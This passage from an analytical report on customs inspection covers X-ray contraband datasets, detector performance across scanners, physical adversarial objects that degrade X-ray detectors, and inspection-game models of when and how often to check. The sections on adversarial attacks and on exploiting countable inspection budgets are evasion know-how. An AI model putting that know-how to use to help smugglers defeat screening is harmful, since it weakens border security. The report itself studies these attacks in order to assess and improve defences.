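SIXray is the most realistic of these datasets in how rarely prohibited items appear. Only 8,929 of its 1,059,231 images, or 0.8%, were originally labeled as containing one. Researchers later searched the supposedly harmless images and found prohibited items in another 2,578. Before that correction, a model that detected one of those items would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

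The 2025 comparison lists only 11,401 images for SIXray, about the number that contain a prohibited item. It apparently left out the million harmless ones, so its scores of 83 to 91% are little help in estimating how often a detector would stop an innocent traveller. In *STING-BEE*, Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built another dataset, STCray, by packing and scanning bags themselves. Scores on STCray have the same limitation, because 98% of its 46,642 scans contain a threat.

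Researchers stage images because real ones are hard to get. *BGM* (2024) attributes the shortage to privacy policies, limited access to scanners, and the need for experienced people to label the images. Staging is also slow. Velayudhan and colleagues spent about 3,109 hours on STCray, or four minutes per scan.

A recent Australian study shows the uses and limits of staged images. A team led by Vanessa Pirotta, a marine biologist at Macquarie University, trained a model to find shark fins, dried seahorses and sea cucumbers in CT scans of luggage. The team made nearly 300 scans and reported 92% accuracy, according to Xinhua's *AI helps detect smuggled seahorses, shark fins in airport scans* (2026). According to Mongabay's *Thinking how traffickers think* (2026), the team hid 68 specimens, most of them from a museum collection of seized goods, in toys, clothes and tin foil, and produced about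 3,500 "bags" with specimens and 2,400 without. There were far fewer scans than bags, which suggests that most of the bags were composite images. A caption in Scientific American confirms that the team inserted some scans of specimens into images of bags. Rapiscan funded the research.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shark fins | 95% | 1–2% |
| Seahorses | 96% | 9% |
| Sea cucumbers | 86% | 1–2% |

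The 92% matches the average of the three detection rates, so it probably doesn't account for false alarms. If one bag in 10,000 at an airport contained seahorses, false alarms would mean officers had to open about 940 flagged bags for each find. The model has also been limited to small luggage and dead, mostly dried animals.

Pirotta told Xinhua that the team could only imitate concealments that authorities had already detected. This is the problem of selective labels again, and it affects both the training and test images, since neither set includes hiding places that authorities have never found. The detection rates therefore apply to smugglers who use known methods. In *Seahorses and shark fins are illegally trafficked* (2026), Pirotta presents the model as a complement to existing methods of detection.

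### Items missing from the training data

An object detector can only report the kinds of items it was trained to find, and it may miss even those if they look different from the training examples. Velayudhan and colleagues warn that a model trained on pistols may miss a rifle because of its shape, or a 3D-printed gun because plastic appears in a different colour in the image.

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, might overcome this. An officer could type the name of any item and the model would look for it, which is called open-vocabulary detection. Wen and colleagues further trained a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, on 52,124 captioned X-ray images. The resulting model, OneFocus, had an mAP50 of 32.2% on their own test images and 18.5% on PIDray. GroundingDINO, an open-vocabulary detector without this training, reached 17.5% on PIDray. Conventional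 detectors trained on PIDray itself score between 78% and 90%.

At least ten of PIDray's 12 categories also appear in the OneFocus training data, so unfamiliar items can't be the main reason for the low score. Wen and colleagues point out that vision-language models are poor at judging exact positions, but that explains only part of the gap. OneFocus also did badly on PIDray when it only had to name the items, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 29.5%, compared with 66.0% on its own test images. Something about PIDray's images seems to have caused difficulty.

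General-purpose models without X-ray training did worse in most of these tests. Velayudhan and colleagues show two scans in which GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed a blade and a 3D-printed gun, while LLaVA-NeXT described the baggage as a medical scan. These models are now old, and those Wen and colleagues tested were small, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

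### A change of scanner

Two scanners can produce different images of the same bag because they differ in design, settings or wear. Researchers use the EDS dataset, which contains images from three machines, to measure how this affects detection. They train a detector on images from one machine and test it on images from another, which gives six combinations.

In *ALDI-ray*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) found that an older detector, Faster R-CNN, averaged an mAP of 40.2% over the six. They then adapted it with ALDI++, which needs images from the new scanner but no labels for them. ALDI++ uses two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher makes predictions on lightly altered images from the new scanner, and the student learns to reproduce those predictions from heavily altered versions of the same images. The student also keeps training on labelled images from the old scanner.

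Adaptation raised the average to 56.4%. The score for knives rose from 16.5 to 41.4%, but umbrellas fell from 85.2 to 77.1%, so a customs service would need to check the score for each type of item. With a newer network inside the detector, ALDI++ scored between 61.5 and 79.4%, depending on the pair of scanners. Heidari and colleagues did not report how that network performs without adaptation, so much of the gain may come from the network. In the 2025 comparison, the best detector averaged 65.3% on EDS without adaptation, which is better than the older detector with adaptation if both studies scored boxes in the same way.

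Performance can fall much further when the bags, the items and the scanner all change together. Velayudhan and colleagues trained several models on STCray and tested them on images from SIXray and PIDray, using only categories common to those two datasets. Faster R-CNN correctly located 1.5% of the items. Their vision-language model, STING-BEE, located 8.7%, or 21.5% if a box needed only a 25% overlap to count. But Wen and colleagues found that OneFocus transferred well to STCray without training on any of its images. It scored 43.1% for locating items, close to the 46.5% of a STING-BEE model trained on STCray.

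Results on one dataset therefore don't reliably predict performance on another, and a customs service that buys a model or replaces a scanner has to test the model and scanner together on its own traffic. This is difficult when the service has few scans of confirmed contraband from the new machine. A smuggler could benefit from a drop in performance without knowing anything about the model.

### Concealment and laboratory attacks

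Ordinary concealment relies on overlapping and dense objects, but the scores on PIDray show that it doesn't always defeat a detector. Velayudhan and colleagues found that STING-BEE could often recognise a heavily obscured item but drew a box around only the visible part, such as the tip of a knife behind cables and a laptop. In one bag it found a battery and missed the explosive. They argue that any alert is enough because an officer will then open the bag. This is true if the officer searches the whole bag, but not if the officer sees a harmless battery on the screen and clears the alert.

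A different threat is adversarial examples, inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail. In 2023, Liu and colleagues published what they described as the first study of physical adversarial attacks on X-ray detectors. They made objects that interfere with a detector when placed in the same bag as a prohibited item, without covering the item.

The researchers first tested the attack in simulation, with full access to the target models. It cut the scores of four detectors from 65–74% to 19–23%. Unoptimised objects of the same size reduced the scores only to 53–68%, so extra clutter accounts for a small part of the effect. The attack hardly affected the detection of large items such as laptops.

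The researchers then made real objects and scanned them in bags with a commercial machine, producing 80 test images. This time they had no access to the target detectors when designing the objects.

| | DOAM detector | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91% | 95% |
| Attack under the best conditions for the attacker | 33% | 25% |
| Objects shifted slightly | 51% | 57% |
| Objects in random positions | 76% | 76% |

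The attack worked without access to the target model, but it was much less effective in less favourable conditions, which rough handling of the suitcase might create.

Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner, but its manufacturer keeps the detection software secret, so they ran the images through detectors they had trained themselves. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes this as a successful attack on a commercial inspection system. The test shows that the effect survives real scanning, but not that it would defeat a product in use at an airport.

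Liu and colleagues also published a dataset of 5,587 images, 840 of them with adversarial objects at four levels of severity. Detection performance fell from 91.7% on clean images to 27.5% at the highest level. This is a drop of 64 percentage points, or 70% of the original score, though they describe it as a drop of up to 60%.

In most of the tests, an attack counted as successful if the detector gave an item the wrong label, so these figures don't directly measure missed contraband. A knife labelled as scissors would still lead to a search. When the researchers instead tried to hide the items from the detector, it missed more of them (1,632 compared with 1,274), although its mAP was higher (38.8% compared with 23.1%). They don't report how many items the detector missed without an attack, so it isn't clear how many misses the attack caused.

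### What defences achieved

Liu and colleagues tested several defences. Adding simple random patches to the training images raised one detector's score under attack from 23% to 47%. Training another detector on examples of the attack itself worked better, and that detector scored 53% under attack and 73% on clean images. Neither defence reduced performance on clean images much, but an attacker could still lower a defended detector's score by 20 points or more. Training on a different, standard attack gave little protection.

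They also trained a classifier to recognise images that contain adversarial objects, and judged it a failure because it classified only 57 to 77% of images correctly. But given one attacked image and one clean image chosen at random, the classifier scored the attacked one higher at least 96% of the time. It ranked the images well but had the wrong cut-off, which a customs service could correct if it had some examples of the attack.

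A later defence, *PBCAT* (2025), trains detectors on images that combine small adversarial patches with imperceptible changes to the whole picture. It aims to protect detectors against various physical attacks, including kinds absent from training. In four videos of people wearing clothes designed to defeat person detectors, an undefended Faster R-CNN often missed them, while one trained with PBCAT detected them in most frames. The videos came from ordinary cameras, and X-ray images have little texture and a different colour scheme, so the method would need to be tested on them separately.

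### What smugglers have actually done

Liu and colleagues used borrowed belongings in a laboratory, and in the other studies researchers packed the bags in place of smugglers. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a smuggler designing a load to evade a particular image model. Smugglers used the known methods, such as false partitions, rip-on/rip-off, and wrapping animal parts in foil or hiding them in toys, before customs had image models. These methods work against officers and dogs as well as software.

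The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Customs would normally release a load that the model missed, and would learn of the mistake only through a later seizure or an informant. Even then, investigators would have trouble telling a deliberate attack from a lucky arrangement of the cargo. A customs service that confirmed an attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

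Still, such attacks are plausibly rare. Developing one takes technical skill and a detector similar to the one at the port, and a human analyst may notice the contraband anyway. An official who reveals which containers customs will open, as happened in Rotterdam, offers a smuggler more certainty. Attacks could become more common if image models start releasing containers without human review, or if attacks become easier to buy.

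### The analyst who reads the image

In most systems a person makes the final judgement, and people make mistakes too. Velayudhan and colleagues mention fatigue, distraction at busy times and overlapping objects as causes. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered artificial pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

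One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence for things they rarely encounter. Suppose each image gives the analyst an impression of suspicion, which averages 0 for lawful loads and D for contraband, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The analyst orders a search when the impression exceeds a threshold t. If b is the share of images that contain contraband, and a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is

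t = D/2 + (1/D) × ln((1 − b)/(kb)).

The threshold rises as b falls, so an analyst will miss more contraband even without getting worse at recognising it. With D at 2.5 and k at 20, the analyst misses less than 1% of contraband when half of the images contain some, 27% when 1% of them do, and 51% when 0.2% do.

Image models can help analysts by making contraband less rare in the images they study. The scanner in the worked example at the start flagged 90% of the contraband, which made up 0.2% of all images but 3.5% of flagged ones. At 3.5%, the same analyst would miss 13% of the contraband in the flagged images. The scanner and analyst together would find 78% of all contraband, compared with 49% for an analyst checking every image without a model. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the lawful loads that a model flags tend to look suspicious to people too. Planted test images can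 also make targets less rare, if analysts take them seriously.

The same effect makes human review weakest for loads that the model has already missed. Among the images that the scanner in that example did not flag, only about one in 4,700 contains contraband. An analyst who checks them will almost never find anything, and so will need very strong evidence before ordering a search.

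## The inspection game and the case for random checks

Fish sellers in Chile and drunk drivers in Rajasthan found it harder to avoid inspectors and police whose movements they could not predict. This can be explained with an inspection game, a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited checks faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. The model also gives a figure for how often customs has to check. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the study of these games grew out of arms control problems in the 1960s and has since spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

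### One importer and one inspector

Suppose an importer decides whether to hide contraband in a consignment, and customs decides whether to examine it without knowing what the importer chose. The importer gains g if customs misses the contraband, loses p if customs finds it, and gets zero for a lawful consignment. In this invented example, g is 10, p is 90, and an examination finds contraband with probability d = 0.8. An examination costs customs 2, and contraband that gets through does harm worth 100.

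| | Customs examines | Customs releases |
|---|---|---|
| Importer smuggles | importer −70, customs −22 | importer 10, customs −100 |
| Importer stays lawful | importer 0, customs −2 | importer 0, customs 0 |

The figures of −70 and −22 are averages. A smuggler whose goods customs examines has a 20% chance of gaining 10 and an 80% chance of losing 90. Customs pays 2 for the examination and still has a 20% chance of suffering the harm of 100.

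No pair of fixed choices is stable, because in each of the four cells one side gains by switching. If customs always examines, the importer stays lawful, so customs could save money by releasing the goods. But if customs always releases the goods, the importer smuggles, and customs would do better to examine. The game does have a stable outcome in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

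### The inspection rate that deters

If customs examines a share q of consignments at random, it catches a smuggler with probability qd. The smuggler's expected gain is

(1 − qd)g − qdp = g − qd(g + p),

which is zero when

q* = g / (d(g + p)).

In the example, q* is 10/(0.8 × 100), or 12.5%. Smuggling loses money on average if the inspection rate is higher than this and makes money if it is lower.

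The less likely an examination is to find contraband, the more consignments customs must examine to deter smuggling. The image analyst in the previous section, who missed 51% of contraband when it was very rare, would need to check 20.4% of consignments. If d is below g/(g + p), here 10%, customs can't deter smuggling even by examining everything. Random checks also have little effect at very low rates. If the EU's 65 product checks per million imported items were random and d were 0.8, they would deter a seller only if the penalty were about 19,000 times the gain.

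The rate has to hold for every group that a smuggler can recognise and join. Suppose customs examines 2% of consignments from trusted companies, which make up 30% of traffic, and 17% of the rest. The average is still 12.5%, but a smuggler using a trusted company expects to gain 10 − 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 8.4, compared with 10 if there were no checks. The additional checks on everyone else achieve nothing in this example, because 12.5% would already have deterred those importers.

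### Why heavier penalties might not reduce smuggling

The equilibrium also determines how often the importer smuggles. Let v be that probability, c the cost of an examination and L the harm from a load that gets through. Examining a consignment prevents expected harm of vdL, so customs is indifferent between examining and releasing when

v* = c / (dL).

Here v* is 2/(0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. Customs would want to examine everything if smuggling were more common than that, and nothing if it were rarer.

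The penalty does not appear in this formula. If the government raises p from 90 to 190, q* falls to 6.25% and v* stays at 2.5%. At the old inspection rate, smuggling would now lose 10 on average, so importers would stop. Inspectors would then find nothing and cut back their checks until smuggling broke even again. The heavier penalty saves customs money but does not reduce smuggling. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, offers this to explain why many field studies failed to find less crime where punishments were higher. Rauhut (2015) argues in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* that the reverse should also hold, because each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. A bonus for inspectors who find contraband would therefore reduce smuggling and leave the inspection rate unchanged.

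The result depends on what the inspector gains from a catch. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) assumes that the inspector keeps the fine and loses as much from an undetected violation as the violator gains. The equilibrium violation rate is then c/(d(g + p)). With the numbers above, the rate is again 2.5% under the original penalty, but the heavier penalty halves it to 1.25% because each catch is worth more to the inspector. The paradox therefore applies to inspectors whose rewards don't rise with the penalty, which is presumably usual for salaried customs officers.

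### Tests with volunteers and train passengers

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction on 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and each potential thief faced one inspector. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it revealed a theft. A thief who was caught kept the 5 points but paid a fine of 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. Everyone played 30 rounds with changing partners. The first of two experiments started with the low fine and the second with the high one.

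The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the averages for the 15 rounds.

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fine, first experiment | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low fine, second experiment | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| High fine, first experiment | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High fine, second experiment | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

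The higher fine reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but by much less than predicted. It also reduced theft, though in theory it should not have. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully strategic. When they simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance, the results resembled those of the volunteers. That comparison is informal, and it doesn't exclude other explanations, such as a dislike of stealing or of risk. Fifteen rounds may also be too few for people to settle into an equilibrium. Even the simulated players who made no random errors swung widely around it for 1,000 rounds.

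A larger experiment suggests that enforcers don't always treat penalties as a substitute for checks. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose the probability of detecting this, from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. The potential taker knew the sanction but not the detection probability. Enforcers chose more detection at higher sanctions when a participant had deliberately set the sanction, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. The experiment had only one round and enforcers earned nothing for a catch, so it doesn't test the equilibrium directly. High sanctions were also rare when participants set them, and only four of those 151 groups ended up with the highest.

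Higher sanctions reduced taking, even though the potential takers did not anticipate the enforcers' behaviour. About a third expected more detection at higher sanctions, another third expected less, and average beliefs hardly changed with the sanction. A government that raises penalties therefore can't assume that offenders will infer anything about the inspection rate.

Public transport offers a rough test of the theory. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), Avenhaus models passengers who can buy a ticket or risk a fine. The model predicts that inspectors will check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and that enough people will travel without a ticket for fines to exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich's inspection rate roughly matched the first prediction, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of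 what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that the inspectors did not adjust enough to differences in when and how people travelled, and that habitual fare dodgers recognised them and got away, whereas the model assumes that passengers cannot see checks coming.

### Announcing the probabilities

The game so far assumes that neither side knows the other's strategy in advance. Under inspector leadership, the inspector announces a randomised inspection plan and commits to it before the other side acts. Customs would announce that it examines slightly more than 12.5% of consignments, but not which ones. The importer's best response is then to always obey the law.

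The announcement cuts customs' expected loss per consignment from 2.5 to 0.25. Without it, the importer smuggles 2.5% of the time, and each smuggled load that goes unexamined does harm worth 100. With it, the only loss is the cost of examinations, which is 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 per consignment. The importer's expected gain is zero in both cases. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves the general result, which goes back to the mathematician Michael Maschler in the 1960s. At exactly 12.5% the importer is indifferent, but the analysis assumes that an indifferent importer obeys the law, because customs could always raise the rate very slightly. The announcement also removes the penalty paradox in this example. Doubling the total stake g + p halves the number of examinations customs needs, and smuggling stays at zero.

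But if the plan works, customs has a reason to abandon it. Once importers obey the law, every examination costs 2 and finds nothing, so customs would save money by quietly stopping. If importers expect this, the announcement has no effect and both sides return to the original equilibrium. Von Stengel describes the commitment as a "roulette wheel" that determines whether to inspect, with a probability that others can verify. Customs might achieve something similar by letting an outside body make the draw and count the completed examinations, much as GasyNet did in Madagascar with the assignment of inspectors. The draws have to stay secret, because a leak like those in Rotterdam would make the announced rate irrelevant.

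Managers have the same problem with their own staff. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees how many offenders its agent catches, but not how hard the agent looks. A low number of catches could mean that checks deter offenders or that the agent hardly checks. Where several levels of effort would produce the same number of catches, the authority can get the agent to make only the lowest. Raising the penalty for offenders can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the most monitoring the authority can get from the agent. A customs service that wants to keep its word should therefore count examinations as well as seizures.

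### False alarms

Examinations can also harm lawful importers, for example when officers wrongly seize goods. Let f be the probability that an examination leads to a false accusation, and h the resulting loss. A lawful importer now expects to lose qfh, so obeying the law is less attractive than before, and the deterring rate rises to

q* = g / (d(g + p) − fh).

Suppose h is 20 and an examination has a d of 90% and an f of 5%. The deterring rate is 10/(90 − 1), or 11.2%. If officers become more suspicious and raise d to 95% but also raise f to 30%, the rate is 10/(95 − 6), which is also 11.2%. Customs would have to examine as many consignments as before, and six times as many lawful importers would suffer.

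Avenhaus analyses a similar choice for arms control, where an inspector can detect more violations by accepting more false alarms. If the inspector only decides whether to verify, and false alarms are possible, the inspected state sometimes cheats in equilibrium. The inspector can prevent this by always verifying and credibly announcing the false alarm rate in advance. The best rate is the lowest one at which the state has no reason to cheat, because a higher rate would only add false accusations.

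Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A false alarm rate of 1% a month gives a lawful company an 11% chance of at least one in a year. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, show that if neither side cares when an alarm occurs, the inspector can judge a procedure by its overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed violation. If timing matters and inspections continue indefinitely, under certain assumptions the right measures are the average time until an alarm when the inspected party is lawful and when it is not. They also note that several international safeguards systems already tell the inspected party what the procedure is.

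### Dresher's game: one inspection, two nights

An inspector with a limited number of checks also has to decide when to use them. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed this problem for arms treaties in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes the players as a customs inspector and a smuggler.

The simplest version has two nights and one inspection. The smuggler makes at most one run and can see whether the inspector has already used the inspection. The inspector scores 1 for catching the smuggler, −1 if a run succeeds and 0 if there is no run. The smuggler's score is the negative of the inspector's. The table gives the inspector's score.

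| | Smuggler waits on the first night | Smuggler goes on the first night |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks the first night | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector saves the check | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector checks on the first night and the smuggler waits, the second night is safe for smuggling. If the inspector saves the check and the smuggler waits, the inspector will certainly check on the second night, so the smuggler stays home.

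Let q be the probability of checking the first night. The inspector's expected score is −q if the smuggler waits and q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 if the smuggler goes. The two scores are equal, at −1/3, when q is 1/3. This score is the value of the game, the best average the inspector can guarantee. The smuggler's best strategy is also to go on the first night with probability 1/3. Tossing a coin to choose the night would be worse for the inspector, because a smuggler who waited would find the second night unguarded half the time.

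Von Stengel solved the game for n periods, m inspections and up to k smuggling runs. The reward for the i-th successful run is rᵢ. Catching the smuggler ends the game, and the penalty is b times the reward that the run would have brought. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i items from n, and let

S(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m).

As long as some inspections remain, but fewer than the remaining periods, the inspector should check the next period with probability

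q = S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m),

and the value of the game is

−[r₁C(n − 1, m) + r₂C(n − 2, m) + … + rₖC(n − k, m)] / S(n, m).

With two periods, one inspection, one run and b = r₁ = 1, S(2, 1) is 3 and S(1, 0) is 1, which gives the 1/3 and −1/3 found above.

The formula for q does not contain k or the rewards, so the inspector can follow the best strategy without knowing how many runs the smuggler plans or whether earlier ones succeeded. This is useful to customs, which never learns what was in the consignments it released. Von Stengel proves that the property holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake.

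Leadership helps the inspector here too. If the inspector commits to the same probabilities, the smuggler does not smuggle while any inspections remain, then smuggles in every remaining period until the planned runs are complete. In the two-night game, if the inspector considers a caught run half as bad as a successful one, commitment reduces the inspector's expected loss from 2/3 to 1/3.

### The cost of a countable budget

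The smuggler in Dresher's game benefits from counting the inspections. Suppose there are ten nights and two inspections, the smuggler plans one run, and the penalty is nine times the reward, as in the opening example. The inspector should check the first night with probability 1/12, or about 8.3%. The smuggler still expects to gain a sixth of the reward, because the inspections may run out before the ten nights do.

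Now suppose customs decides independently each night whether to inspect, with a 20% chance of doing so. On average it still inspects twice in ten nights, but the smuggler can never be sure that the inspections are over. A run on any night has an expected gain of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and any inspection rate above 10% would also produce an expected loss. The disadvantage is a variable workload. At a rate of 20%, customs would need more than two inspections in about a third of all ten-night periods, compared with about 7% of them at a rate of 10%. Von Stengel mentions a similar possible extension, in which a treaty would specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public randomising device. The calculation is a reason for customs to keep some staff in reserve rather than give each port a fixed monthly quota that smugglers can watch run out.

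### Patrol boats and border crossings

Operations researchers soon applied Dresher's game to smuggling at sea. In a model by Thomas and Nisgav, a smuggler has a limited number of nights to cross a strait, and customs has one or two patrol boats. Thomas and Nisgav solved the model numerically, one stage at a time. *A generalized inspection game* (Baston and Bostock, 1991) extended it and gave an explicit solution. It also dropped the assumption that a patrol always catches a smuggler it meets, and let the chance of capture depend on how many boats are out, so customs has to decide how many boats to send as well as when.

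These models concern a single route and a smuggler who stops once caught. *A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border* (Darlington, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2022) models smugglers who keep sending small loads through several crossings. In each period, a single patrol chooses one crossing to guard and pays the cost of getting there. The smugglers, who know where the patrol was in the previous period, choose how much to send through each crossing. The patrol seizes everything at the crossing it guards and nothing elsewhere.

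If travel costs nothing and the penalty is proportional to the load, each crossing has its own q*. If a seizure costs the smugglers three times what a successful load earns, the patrol has to guard each crossing at least 25% of the time. By choosing among crossings at random, it can guard four often enough, but not five. Travel costs make this harder because they give the patrol a reason to stay where it is. If it stays 70% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other three crossings, each of those is guarded only 10% of the time, and the smugglers know which three they are.

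Darlington and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is the same whether the smugglers cooperate or act separately, because nothing they do affects where the patrol goes next. This would not hold if a gang could draw the patrol away with a decoy load. They also cite a system by Pita and colleagues that uses a leadership model to randomise security patrols at Los Angeles airport. Its developers reported very positive feedback, which does not measure deterrence.

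### Smugglers who guess, imitate and care what others do

Calculating q* requires knowing the smuggler's payoffs, but the gain varies from one smuggler to another and customs can only estimate it. With p at 90 and d at 0.8, an inspection rate of 12.5% deters smugglers who stand to gain up to 10, but deterring one who stands to gain 30 takes a rate of 31.25%. Customs can choose a rate that deters most smugglers, but it may not be able to afford one that deters all of them.

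Smugglers may also be unable to do the calculation. Kolokoltsov and colleagues replace the rational offender with a large population of people who occasionally compare themselves with someone else and may copy whoever is doing better. The share of violators, v, then changes at the rate

dv/dt = Kv(1 − v)(g − qd(g + p)),

where K measures how quickly people change their behaviour. The last bracket is the smuggler's expected gain from the start of this section, so smuggling spreads when q is below q* and declines when q is above it. If the inspector always responds optimally to the current violation rate, and each additional inspection costs more than the last, the population settles at an equilibrium where the inspection rate is exactly q*. Nobody in the population needs to know the formula.

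The result changes if inspectors imitate one another too. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), Ishikawa and Fontanari show that very large populations then go through cycles in which crime rises, more inspectors find checking worthwhile, crime falls, and inspectors stop checking. In smaller populations, chance eventually breaks the cycle and everyone on each side ends up behaving alike. High penalties make crime more likely to disappear, which restores their deterrent effect. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also tend to eliminate it, while intermediate penalties carry the greatest risk that everyone becomes a criminal.

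Their strangest result is that when there are very few inspectors, penalties no longer matter, and crime takes over if it starts out rare but dies out if it starts out common. When crime is rare, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so the few inspectors soon stop, and the others have no active inspector left to copy. This seems to happen because the model relies purely on imitation, so a behaviour that has disappeared can never return. A real customs service can order new inspections after a scandal, and new smugglers can enter the trade. The result is still a reason not to let staff base how much they inspect on how much they have recently found.

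Finally, people may obey the law because others do. Kolokoltsov and colleagues add a social penalty for offending that is high when violations are rare and falls sharply once they become common. The same fine can then lead to either a low or a high violation rate, depending on how common violations were before. A government could lower the fine in several steps with little effect, then cross a threshold at which violations jump. Restoring the old fine would not be enough to bring them back down, because the social penalty would by then be low.

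## Dividing inspections between high-risk and low-risk groups

A risk score ranks consignments, but it doesn't determine how much more often customs should examine the risky ones. If officers examine only the top of the list, everyone else can smuggle freely, and if they examine everything at the same rate, they make no use of the score. The best division of inspections depends on whether smugglers can change the group they appear to belong to.

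### The square-root rule

Suppose first that nobody responds to the checks. In Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, an authority looks for one offender among N people. It knows the probability rᵢ that person i is the offender, picks people at random one at a time, and keeps no record of those it has already cleared. If each draw picks person i with probability qᵢ, reaching that person takes 1/qᵢ checks on average. The expected number of checks is therefore

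r₁/q₁ + r₂/q₂ + … + r_N/q_N.

Suppose person i is the offender with probability rᵢ, and each check independently selects them with probability qᵢ. Finding the offender then takes Σ rᵢ/qᵢ checks on average. Raising qᵢ slightly reduces this average by rᵢ/qᵢ² per unit of added probability. Since the q's must add up to 1, the average is smallest when this reduction is the same for everyone, which makes qᵢ proportional to the square root of rᵢ. Someone who is 100 times as likely to be the offender as someone else should therefore be checked ten times as often.

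For example, suppose one of 1,000 importers is a smuggler, and each of the 100 high-risk importers is 100 times as likely to be the smuggler as each of the other 900.

| Checks per importer | Share of checks on high-risk group | Average checks if smuggler is high-risk | Average checks if smuggler is low-risk | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to risk | 92% | 109 | 10,900 | 1,000 |
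| Proportional to square root of risk | 53% | 190 | 1,900 | 331 |

Checking importers in proportion to their risk, which Press calls strong profiling, finds a smuggler no faster than ignoring the risks. Officers keep examining the same innocent high-risk importers and take a very long time to reach a smuggler rated low-risk. The title of Schneier's blog post about the study, *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*, overstates this result, because the square-root rule also uses a profile and is three times as fast as random screening.

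The better the profile, the further the rule departs from equal checks. In an interview for ASIS International's *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* (2009), Press doubted that any profile could pick out people more than about ten times as likely as average to be terrorists. Under the rule, such people would get only about three times as many checks as average, and Press questioned whether that was worth the social cost. Customs scores can distinguish risk better. The 1% of Nigerian declarations that DATE ranked riskiest were about 41 times as likely as the average declaration to be fraudulent, so the rule would justify about six times as many checks.

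### One chance or many

The square-root rule minimises the time until the authority finds an offender who keeps coming back. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that an airport has only one chance to stop someone carrying a bomb, so it should minimise the probability that this person gets through. With perfect information about risk, it would do that by checking only the people with the highest risks. Meng gives an example with 880 passengers, one of whom is a terrorist, and enough staff to check 220. The terrorist escapes 15% of the time if staff check the 220 riskiest passengers, 33.75% of the time under the square-root rule, and 75% of the time if everyone is equally likely to be checked.

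Concentrating checks on high-risk passengers helps less if the offender has to pass many times and staff use the same probabilities each time. Meng shows that the strategy with the lowest chance of escape approaches equal checks for everyone as the number of passes grows. In the example, equal checks start to outperform the square-root rule at 15 passes, because the rule checks low-risk passengers only one time in eight.

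For customs, finding a single container of cocaine is like the airport problem, while catching a company that undervalues its imports every week is like the problem Press analysed. But unlike the authority in Press's model, customs keeps records. If one check could clear an importer for good, officers who started with the riskiest of the 1,000 importers would need about 92 checks on average rather than 331.

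Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, work out how practical conditions change the search. In one example, customs has a credible tip that one of the 5,000 containers on a ship holds something illegal. If officers can unload the whole ship first and an examination never misses, they should examine the containers in order of risk, starting with the highest. If they must decide about each container as it leaves the ship, they can't control the order, and the search takes longer on average.

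Examinations that can miss contraband call for a different order. Officers should always choose the container with the highest value of

r(1 − d)ᵐd,

where r is the container's original risk, d is the detection probability and m is the number of times they have already examined it without finding anything. With a d of 80%, one clean examination cuts this value to a fifth. A container that started at 10% should then have the same priority as an unopened one at 2%, so officers may need to open a very suspicious container twice before they open some of the others once.

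Hoogstrate and Klaassen also find that, when the authority keeps no records, people who pass the checkpoint more often should face a lower chance of inspection each time. Otherwise, frequent travellers use up inspections just because they pass more often. All these results assume that the authority knows the risks exactly and that nobody deliberately changes them.

### What happens when smugglers can switch groups

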